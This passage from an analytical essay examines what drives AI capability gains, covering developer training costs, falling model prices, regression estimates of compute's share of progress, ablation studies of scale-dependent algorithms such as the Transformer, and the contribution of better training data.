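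Anthropic's figures allow a very rough estimate of what a capability gain costs. If its best model improved at the frontier's pace, it took about 8.6 months to gain ten points. At the spending rate of early 2026, training, research and internal use over that time would have cost $8.5 billion. This somewhat overstates the cost of the gain because Anthropic's staff also use Claude for work unrelated to research. If final training runs made up a tenth of this spending, the same share as at OpenAI, they would have cost $850 million. That is close to the $1.1 billion in the worked example, although the two companies may divide their compute differently.

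Staff and data are additional costs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports that Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, so its operating costs were about $17 billion. Subtracting compute leaves $8 billion. The Tom's Hardware figures imply that about $3 billion of this went to partner fees and marketing, leaving roughly $5 billion for salaries, pay in shares, data, offices and everything else. Spending on staff and data was therefore large, but probably below the $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

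Data is the hardest of these costs to estimate. Cottier and colleagues left it out of their estimates, and Anthropic combines it with other research spending in its main cost categories. Besides text, developers now need reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks with a way to check the model's answers), which they have to build or buy from specialised firms. Better environments can raise capability with little extra compute, so an estimate based only on FLOP can miss part of what a developer paid for the gain.

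OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, according to leaked accounts reported in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. OpenAI's research costs now also include coding agents, AI programs that write and run code for researchers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' spending on these agents has been doubling roughly every month. At that pace, spending would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the growth has to slow soon, but agents could become a substantial research cost before it does.

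### The price of old and new capabilities

The cost of matching an existing capability falls quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the fall in the price of running models between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest prices on offer for those tokens. They then fitted this equation to the results:

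log(price) = a + b × log(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × years

The variable c measures how fast the price of a given score falls. Gundlach and colleagues focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition. It fell 4.7-fold a year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software problems, but that estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its 90 per cent interval includes price increases.

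Other estimates show much faster declines. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier Epoch AI analysis that found the price per token for a given level of performance fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Lu cites Stanford's *AI Index*, which found that the cost of matching GPT-3.5 on a broad exam fell more than 280-fold in two years, or about 17-fold a year. Both estimates cover the earlier period, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Prices per token can also exaggerate the decline, because reasoning models use many more tokens per answer.

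Some of the decline comes from competition and cheaper chips. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so sellers can't charge much more than the cost of computing. The price of achieving a given score with them fell about 4.6-fold a year. After adjusting for the fall in hardware prices, the researchers attribute the remaining decline of about 3.2-fold a year to algorithmic progress.

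The threefold rate depends on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, including those that earlier models had beaten on both score and price, the same calculation for GPQA-Diamond gives 0.85, meaning no progress. Developers may have designed some of those models for speed or for other tasks. The threefold rate measures the cost of running models, so it only weakly supports using the same rate for training in the worked example.

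Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Both trends can occur at once. If the price of a given amount of computing falls to a tenth but the next improvement takes 30 times as much computing, the best model costs three times as much to run.

Higher spending also accounts for some of the rise in benchmark scores. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models at the same running cost, the yearly improvement on GPQA-Diamond was about half as large. Controlling for cost mattered much less on the AIME questions, possibly because reinforcement learning improved mathematical ability without making each answer more expensive. It made no difference among the seven models that had set records on GPQA-Diamond, but with so few models, the method can hardly separate the effect of higher spending from that of time.

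Prices have kept falling in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5. The company attributes this to lower prices and greater efficiency.

Higher running costs can also raise training costs. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at each problem, so longer answers make training more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues consider it plausible that the two costs rise together, though they did not measure training costs. If so, a frontier developer would pay more to train and run its best model, while its competitors could match last year's model for a fraction of the original cost.

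## Statistical estimates of compute's share of past progress

Researchers use regression to separate the effects of compute and better methods across many developers' models. Regression estimates how strongly an outcome, such as a test score, moves with each of several inputs. Researchers' estimates of compute's share of past progress range from under a third to all of the gain, largely because they choose different models and define the share differently.

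### Image classification

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, studied about a hundred models that sort photographs into categories. All the models had results on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The analysis starts from AlexNet, a 2012 model, and uses this equation:

accuracy = S(a₁ + a₂ × years + a₃ × ln compute) × S(b₁ + b₂ × years + b₃ × ln images)

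S is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and years are counted from 2012. The terms a₂ and b₂ represent better algorithms because they capture the improvement over time that more compute and images do not explain. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

The equation multiplies the two curves, so the gain from one input depends on the level of the others. Erdil and Besiroglu divided the total gain among the inputs using Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes.

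In an invented example, a classifier starts at 60 per cent accuracy. More compute alone would raise it to 70 per cent, better algorithms alone to 66, and both together to 84. Compute adds 10 points if it is added first and 18 if it is added second, for an average of 14. Algorithms add 6 or 14 points, for an average of 10. Compute's Shapley share is its average contribution divided by the total gain, or 14 out of 24 points, which is 58 per cent.

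Epoch AI's summary of the study rounds the overall result to 45 per cent from compute, 45 per cent from algorithms and 10 per cent from data. The split varies a lot between pairs of models. Algorithms account for 71 per cent of the gain from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101. The gain from ResNeXt-101 to the later BiT-L is 50 per cent from compute, 25 per cent from algorithms and 25 per cent from additional images.

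The main weakness is the small dataset. Quite different values of the constants fit it almost equally well, so Erdil and Besiroglu had to restrict the values in advance. They also assumed that algorithms improved at a constant pace, because they could not tell from the data whether the pace had changed.

The study also found a problem with a simpler method, which measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy falls. The halving time was 7.7 months for 60 per cent accuracy but less than a month for 88 per cent. Older algorithms might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a difficult target, if they could reach it at all, so difficult targets make algorithmic progress look more important.

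### Language models up to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a similar approach on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted the text in three standard collections, and added a time trend to each part of Hoffmann's scaling law:

L = (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−p × years) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−q × years)

As before, L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constants p and q measure how quickly better methods reduce the loss for a given model and dataset size. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation and compared how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit.

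"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates, in its preferred model, that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is 2.7-fold algorithmic progress a year, which later work usually rounds to threefold. A recalculation with updated data in Epoch AI's newsletter essay gives a much wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

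One of two estimates of compute's share by Ho and Besiroglu's team compares the growth in training compute with the gains from better algorithms. If the trend in algorithmic progress held from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms had the same effect by the end as increasing compute about 22,000-fold, while actual training compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58 per cent of the combined growth, which the paper describes as slightly under two thirds.

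The other estimate uses Shapley values and attributes 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to compute. It compares pairs of well-known models, so the result depends on how much more compute the later model used. Larger models and more training text account for 59 per cent of the gain from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but 93 per cent of the gain from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3. These figures count additional training text as compute, whereas the image study listed data separately. If the image study had also counted data as compute, compute's share would have been about 55 per cent.

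The researchers acknowledge that better algorithms and larger training runs arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The 22,000-fold figure comes from extending the yearly trend over nine years. The researchers never observed a gain close to that size in their data, and nobody has shown that a tiny modern model can match an old one that much larger. The study also covers only pre-training, so it omits gains from post-training, including those in reasoning models.

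### The frontier and the field since 2022

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, assembled a larger and more recent dataset of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most come from a public leaderboard for open-weight models, and many are variants of the same base models. The outcome is each model's score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for random guessing. The regression is:

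ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀ compute + date effect + developer effect + remainder

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. Ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50 per cent (log-odds of 0) to 69 per cent. Release dates are divided into three periods, and the date effect is the same for all models released in the same period. It represents algorithmic progress that developers share. The developer effect represents a company's lasting advantage in methods or data, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder covers everything specific to an individual model.

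Dividing a date effect by the slope of 0.789 gives the equivalent increase in compute, as a power of ten. The effect for the last period is 0.692, so shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789), or 7.5. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart, so this is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the rate in the 2024 study. Oddly, the whole gain had appeared by the middle period, whose effect is 0.702.

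Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in scores. Date and developer effects together explain another 21 per cent, and the remaining 47 per cent is specific to individual models. After controlling for developer and date, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match models at the 90th percentile. Fine-tuning for particular tasks may explain some of that difference.

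Compute accounts for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. This is consistent with the 32 per cent figure, which is compute's share of the differences among models in a crowded field. The higher figure applies to the best models, which used far more compute than most.

The frontier comparison runs from Meta's Llama 2 70B, with a score of 30.2 per cent, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6 per cent. By the study's figures, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between them. The gain breaks down as follows:

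| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 |
| Total, with rounding | +2.5 |

Compute alone would have produced more than the whole gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, but GPT-4.5 used compute unusually inefficiently for an OpenAI model. The study's more widely quoted percentages break down each model's score rather than the gain between them. By that measure, compute's share rose from 77 per cent for Llama 2 70B to 88 per cent for GPT-4.5.

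The result depends heavily on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI has not published the figure, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate from the website LifeArchitect, which works out at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knew of. If GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4, and the slope stayed the same, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.2.

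Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates, which makes DeepSeek V3 the top model. They report that compute remains the main source of frontier gains. But the contributions they list add up to 1.2, while the scores of Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek V3 imply a gain of 1.8. Their figure for DeepSeek V3's compute, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, also appears to count all 671 billion of its parameters, although the model uses only 37 billion for each token. Counting only those 37 billion gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is four times Llama 2 70B's compute instead of nearly 80 times. At the same slope, compute would then explain only about 0.5 of the 1.8.

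The slope is uncertain for large models. Among the 61 above-median-compute models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.467 to the log-odds, while the date effect for the last period is 0.799. With these values, compute accounts for about 1.7 points of the 2.5-point gain between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, or roughly two thirds. This calculation still uses the high estimate of GPT-4.5's compute.

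The sample also omits most of the change that reasoning models brought. It ends in March 2025, and Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the models' run-time compute. The best model left in the sample is GPT-4.5, which scores 2.09 on the capability scale from Ho and colleagues' 2025 *Rosetta Stone* paper, while o1, which OpenAI released earlier, scores 2.28. When Mertens and colleagues included the reasoning models, they found that frontier progress depended less on compute, although compute remained the largest factor.

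The choice of benchmark probably matters less than the choice of models. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, shared algorithmic progress had the same effect as using 11 times as much compute, instead of 7.5 times. Compute's share of the top model's score was 75 per cent in the first period and 73 per cent in the last.

### The split on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The *Rosetta Stone* paper allows another estimate, which draws on many benchmarks and includes reasoning models. Ho and colleagues fixed the slope k at 0.168, its average for the Llama models, and then calculated the constant b, which represents the quality of a model's algorithms and data, for all the other models.

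Among frontier models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 units a year, equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. Fivefold annual growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.270 units a year. Together these make 0.567 units a year, close to the 0.55 by which the frontier actually rose. Compute therefore accounts for 48 per cent of the progress, or about 6.4 points a year on the ECI's scale, and better methods account for the other 7.1 or so.

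Compute's estimated share of past progress depends on which model family is used to estimate the slope. It is 49 per cent with the original Llama, 55 per cent with Llama 2 and 33 per cent with Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, which implies 20-fold algorithmic progress a year, but they found no strong reason to exclude it.

The steeper slope from Cunningham and colleagues, 6.5 ECI points per natural-log unit, gives a much larger share. At that slope, fivefold annual growth in compute adds 10.5 points a year (6.5 × ln 5). Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so compute would account for three quarters of the rise. The remaining 3.5 points correspond to 1.7-fold algorithmic progress a year, well below the central estimates in the studies above. The steeper slope probably includes some gains from better methods,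 so three quarters is likely too high.

Both calculations combine a recent rate of progress with the average growth in compute since 2020. If, for illustration, training compute only doubled each year after September 2024, it would account for 20 per cent of the 14 points at the lower slope and 32 per cent at the higher one. Epoch AI has observed that capabilities recently improved without much growth in training compute, which suggests that the share has fallen.

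### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Much of the disagreement over compute's share comes from different estimates of how fast algorithms improve. If training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of g, compute's share of the growth in effective compute is ln 5 ÷ (ln 5 + ln g). The table applies this formula to the main estimates and shows how many ECI points a tenfold increase in compute would have to add for the frontier to rise by 14 points a year.

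| Algorithmic progress a year | Source of the rate | Compute's share | ECI points needed per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Anson Ho's range, Epoch AI | 70% | 14.0 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 study | 59% | 11.9 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 study | 47% | 9.5 |
| 10× | Anson Ho's best guess, Epoch AI | 41% | 8.2 |
| 50× | High end of Anson Ho's range, Epoch AI | 29% | 5.8 |

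The slopes from the Llama families and from comparisons across models range from 6.6 to 15 points, so they are evidence against only the fastest rate in the table. The average slope within the Llama families is 9.2 points, which fits best with a rate of six or seven.

Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026. The pre-training estimates he collected run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error ranges. His best guess is tenfold a year, which is higher than most formal studies found, partly because it includes post-training. Early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics benchmarks, but developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to measure a trend.

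Some of the highest estimates measure catch-up progress. In 2025, Aaron Scher took a series of capability levels and tracked how the least training compute needed to reach each one fell over time. The median rate of decline across levels was 16-fold a year, as Epoch AI reports, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to 200-fold.

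Distillation can make catch-up look faster than frontier progress, because the count for a small model leaves out the compute that went into the larger model it learned from. Reasoning models can also reach a given score with less training compute because they use more compute at run time. Mertens and colleagues also found rapid catch-up, with the compute needed to score 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro falling 50-fold over their sample among major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

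A critic claimed that Scher's result depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers had reportedly used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any efficient model that followed would seem to show a large improvement in algorithms. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the claim was wrong.

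The method still has the weakness described in the objection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and reached a similar level with much less estimated compute, but algorithms did not improve that much in a week. In an extreme case from Epoch AI's essay, GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, compute efficiency would improve 244 million-fold (5¹²) in a year. Scher's results for individual capability levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, so the median is more reliable than the average.

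*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a more general problem. The 2024 language-model study assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. If laboratories with better methods also use more compute, the regression attributes some of the gain from those methods to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use less compute, the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high.

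An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute really adds 9 ECI points, and the frontier rises by 14 points in a year while compute grows fivefold. Compute then accounts for 6.3 points, and algorithmic progress accounts for the other 7.7, which is equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute.

Now suppose a researcher estimates the slope from two laboratories, one of which uses ten times as much compute as the other. If the larger laboratory also has better methods that add 6 points, the gap between their models is 15 points. The researcher would then attribute 10.5 of the year's 14 points to compute and estimate algorithmic progress at only 1.7-fold. If the larger laboratory has worse methods that subtract 4 points, the gap is 5 points. The researcher would then attribute only 3.5 points to compute and estimate algorithmic progress at 126-fold.

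Anson Ho considers this objection potentially devastating for his own 2024 paper and says the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. His 2025 study avoids part of the problem by estimating its slope from models with the same training recipe, but it has data on only three model families. Mertens and colleagues use developer effects, which remove lasting differences between companies but not the bias that arises if a company saves its best methods for its largest training runs.

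Better data accounts for some of what these studies call algorithmic progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3 came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold progress a year, DeepSeek V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. Anson Ho doubts that design changes could explain such a gain and thinks that much of it came from filtered and synthetic training data. Developers spend billions of dollars on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Investors therefore paid for some of the progress that regressions attribute to algorithms, so money's share of progress is not the same as compute's.

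### Why a share does not give the effect of a budget cut

When a gain needed several inputs, removing one of them can cost more than its share.

In the invented classifier example, compute's Shapley share was 58 per cent, but removing the additional compute would have eliminated 75 per cent of the gain. Accuracy would have reached 66 per cent instead of 84, a loss of 18 of the 24 points gained. Without the better algorithms, the loss would have been 14 points, or 58 per cent of the gain. The two losses add up to more than the whole gain because 8 of the points appear only when both inputs are present. The Shapley method gives each input half of those 8 points, but removing either input loses all 8.

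Compute and algorithms seem to depend on each other. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues found that switching to the Transformer gave the same gain as using 7.2 times as much compute with older designs. They note that this may understate its importance, because the Transformer may have made it easier to use additional compute productively. Gains from algorithms also depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) links most of the measured efficiency gains to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, whose advantage grows with scale.

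Under the *Rosetta Stone* paper's split between compute and algorithms, yearly progress would have been 48 per cent lower if compute had stopped growing and algorithms had improved as before. It would have been 74 per cent lower if half of the algorithmic progress had also depended on growing compute.

A flat budget would have slowed progress less than a freeze in compute, because chips would still have become cheaper. With price-performance rising 1.49× a year and algorithmic progress unaffected, a flat budget would have reduced yearly progress by about 36 per cent. The loss would have been larger if laboratories had also cut back on experiments and data, and smaller if a shortage of compute had led researchers to work harder on efficiency. Few historical cases could show which effect would have been stronger.

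## Experiments on whether new algorithms work without more compute

Researchers can test how well a new algorithm works with less compute by training models with and without it at a level of compute they choose. Statistics on released models cannot show this. The few published experiments are small, but they suggest that most innovations save a modest fraction of compute that stays fairly constant as training runs grow, while a handful save a larger fraction in larger runs.

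### Measuring the compute an innovation saves

In an ablation, researchers remove one innovation from a working recipe, train the model again and see how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. They call the ratio the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = compute needed without the innovation ÷ compute needed with it

If a model needs 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP without an innovation and 2 × 10¹⁵ with it, the innovation gives a 1.5-fold gain in compute efficiency. An ablation measures this gain at only one scale. In a scaling experiment, researchers train models of many sizes with and without the innovation, fit a curve to each set of results and measure the distance between the curves.

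Capability can be modelled as k × ln F + b, where F is compute. Some innovations raise b, which shifts the line of capability against log compute upward without changing its slope, so a small laboratory saves the same fraction of its compute as a large one. Other innovations raise k, which makes the line steeper, so the fraction saved grows with the amount of compute.

Suppose an old method adds 9 ECI points for every tenfold increase in compute, a new method adds 12, and the two perform equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP. At 10²³ FLOP, the new method is 9 points ahead, and the old method would need ten times the compute to match it. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the old method would need a hundred times the compute. A laboratory that stopped at 10²³ FLOP would never get more than the tenfold saving, even with the same algorithm as its larger rivals.

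In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues assumed that all algorithmic progress raises b. They acknowledged that some of it might raise k, but left that question for future work.

### What small ablations explain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach's team at MIT tried to attribute the 22,000-fold efficiency gain estimated in Ho's 2024 study to particular innovations. They ran ablations on a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which takes a Transformer about 10¹⁵ FLOP.

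Most of the savings were small. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and moving it earlier in each layer gave a gain of 1.87. A newer way of encoding each token's position in the text gave 1.44, and a newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, gave 1.17. Changes to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the model adjusts during training, made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

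These savings also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since the original Transformer gives 3.55, but when the team reversed all four at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute. The researchers suggest that an old component may work worse in a modern model than it did in the original, so removing changes one at a time tends to exaggerate their importance.

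With every tested improvement included, the modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design. The team also used estimates from other studies for three improvements that are hard to test at this size: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, the four factors come to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

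### Savings that grow with scale

Much of the missing gain may come from changes whose benefits are small in a small model. Gundlach's team trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, the largest with 29 million and 20.5 million parameters. The latest revision of the paper, which raises the Transformer's advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP from 6.3-fold to 7.9-fold, gives these fitted curves:

Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 ÷ C^0.093

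LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 ÷ C^0.067

As before, C is training compute, and 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute removes. To match a Transformer, an LSTM needs compute proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power of 0.093 ÷ 0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its compute advantage by about 2.4. Reversing the four later changes to the Transformer lowered its exponent only to 0.089, so those changes mostly shifted the curve rather than steepening it.

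The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers divide compute between parameters and text. Kaplan's 2020 scaling law implied that most extra compute should go into larger models. Hoffmann's 2022 study showed that training text should grow much faster than Kaplan's law implied. Gundlach's team calculated the saving from Hoffmann's formula rather than by experiment. The saving is 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and grows roughly with the square root of compute in much larger runs.

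The team then extended its curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for the frontier in 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Innovations with a constant saving | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the gain. An earlier version of the paper put their share at 91 per cent for a 2025 frontier of 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The new total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Better data or many small innovations could explain the difference, but so could an error in the fitted curves.

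The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so extending their curve to 10²³ covers more than five orders of magnitude. The advantage could grow at a different rate outside the tested range. The team's frontier figures also follow the trend for notable models in general, so even 10²³ FLOP is far below the real frontier. Grok 4 used about 2,500 times as much compute as the team's figure for 2025.

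When Gundlach's team made the difference between the two exponents 25 per cent smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain throughout that range, so this conclusion is more certain than the total. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and little time on LSTMs, so better tuning might make LSTMs look more efficient at large scales.

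The 88 per cent may also be too low. Gundlach's team treated the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of 2. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports that the advantage of these models over ordinary Transformers grows with compute, and predicts a gain of more than sevenfold at 10²² FLOP for one design. Replacing the 2 with 7 would raise the total to about 11,800-fold and the scale-dependent share to 97 per cent. This assumes that the 2.6 in the table includes the factor of 2, as the arithmetic suggests. Some of the better designs also date from after 2023.

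If savings grow with scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which old method researchers use for comparison. In the team's example, a developer trains ever larger mixture-of-experts models without changing the method. The models' efficiency rises 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs but does not rise at all compared with ordinary Transformers. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, therefore considers the often-cited eight-month halving time from Ho's 2024 study mostly an artefact, because he thinks the study repeatedly counts a one-time switch as new algorithmic progress.

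### A second set of tests

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compute-independent innovations, which give similar gains at low and high compute, from compute-dependent ones, which bring large benefits in bigger runs but do little at low compute or make a model worse. It classifies the Transformer, sparse attention (in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones) and mixture-of-experts models as compute-dependent.

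Sanderson and colleagues based this classification mainly on published results. In the original 2017 tests on translation, for example, the larger Transformer used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and performed about as well as an older system that used 52 times as much compute (1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP). A comparison involving the smaller Transformer gave a 23-fold difference, so they estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50.

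The paper's own tests used nanoGPT, a simple program for training small GPT-style models, at two scales. Three compute-independent innovations together gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent innovations made the models worse at the smaller scale and roughly matched the baseline at the larger one. This fits the theory, but the tests did not reach a scale at which these innovations saved any compute.

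One of the three compute-independent innovations was FlashAttention, which makes better use of a chip's memory. According to Gundlach's team, it shortens training without changing the number of FLOP, so part of the 3.5-fold gain may be extra speed. Even the full 3.5-fold gain is small compared with the Transformer's. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an article about the same study, Josephson (2025) suggests that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain. The figure is a judgement based on past studies, and nearly all the advances behind it are the Transformer and its derivatives.

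### What a spending freeze would remove

When compute stops growing, a laboratory keeps the savings it already has but misses the further savings that larger runs would have brought. The 88 per cent share is therefore not the fraction of algorithmic progress that a freeze would have prevented, since part of the Transformer's advantage appears even in small runs. Gundlach's team estimates that all innovations together give about a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

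*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses figures from the first version of the MIT paper to calculate how much efficiency would have improved without more compute. By its calculation, efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute rose, but would have improved only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would have taken about 13 months to double instead of about 7.

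The 155-fold gain is about half of the 21,400-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, so roughly half of the measured algorithmic progress depended on growing compute. Under the *Rosetta Stone* paper's split, a dependence of that size would raise the share of yearly progress lost in a compute freeze from 48 to 74 per cent.

The loss would probably have been larger in a freeze that began after laboratories had adopted the Transformer, because that switch supplied almost all of the 155-fold gain. The innovations with a constant saving in the MIT study together give only a 2.6-fold gain. That is about 17 per cent a year from 2017 to 2023, compared with the several-fold yearly gains that most statistical studies report. But the MIT experiments measured only how well models predict text and did not test better data or post-training.

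### Better data

Better data could explain progress that architecture does not. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's larger datasets, which also match benchmark tasks much more closely. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam questions. Millidge writes from experience and offers little detailed evidence, but he proposes training old and new architectures and set-ups on both old and new data, with the same compute, which could settle the matter.

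In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran a small version of this experiment. They trained models using different combinations of model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the 2019 data, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain over the 2019 recipe.

Multiplying these gains together gives 44-fold, but Patel and Han estimate the joint improvement at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The recipes alone improved by 24 per cent a year. Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, independently guesses about 30 per cent a year for changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself. Together with the 17 per cent from the MIT study, these estimates suggest that public improvements to architecture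 and training methods have been slow at a fixed, small scale.

Byrnes also checked his view against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He attributes the 600-fold fall in cost to cheaper hardware (sixfold), better learning algorithms (fivefold), engineering for particular hardware (2.5-fold) and better data (eightfold). Only the total is based on actual costs, and the last three factors are rough guesses. If they are about right, algorithms and data together made training 40 times as efficient in seven years, or 1.7 times a year, which is close to Patel and Han's rate.

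The data explanation is compatible with the MIT results. The 22,000-fold estimate measured how well models predict ordinary text, and training on exam-style questions can raise exam scores without improving that prediction. Architecture could therefore account for most of the gain in prediction, and data for much of the gain on benchmarks.

Some data improvements also lose value as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared raw web text with five filtered versions of the same 670-million-token sample. Filtering helped small models, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the raw text if trained for long enough, because filtering had also removed useful material. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of a large web collection could beat using one standard filter at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That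 is 2,000 times Grok 4's training compute, so filtering may remain useful for years.

A compute freeze would not reduce this kind of saving, but a general funding shortfall might, because companies pay specialists to write examples and buy reinforcement-learning environments. Patel and Han studied only public datasets, mostly different selections from the same web crawl, so their experiment does not show how much this paid work adds.

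### Progress without larger training runs

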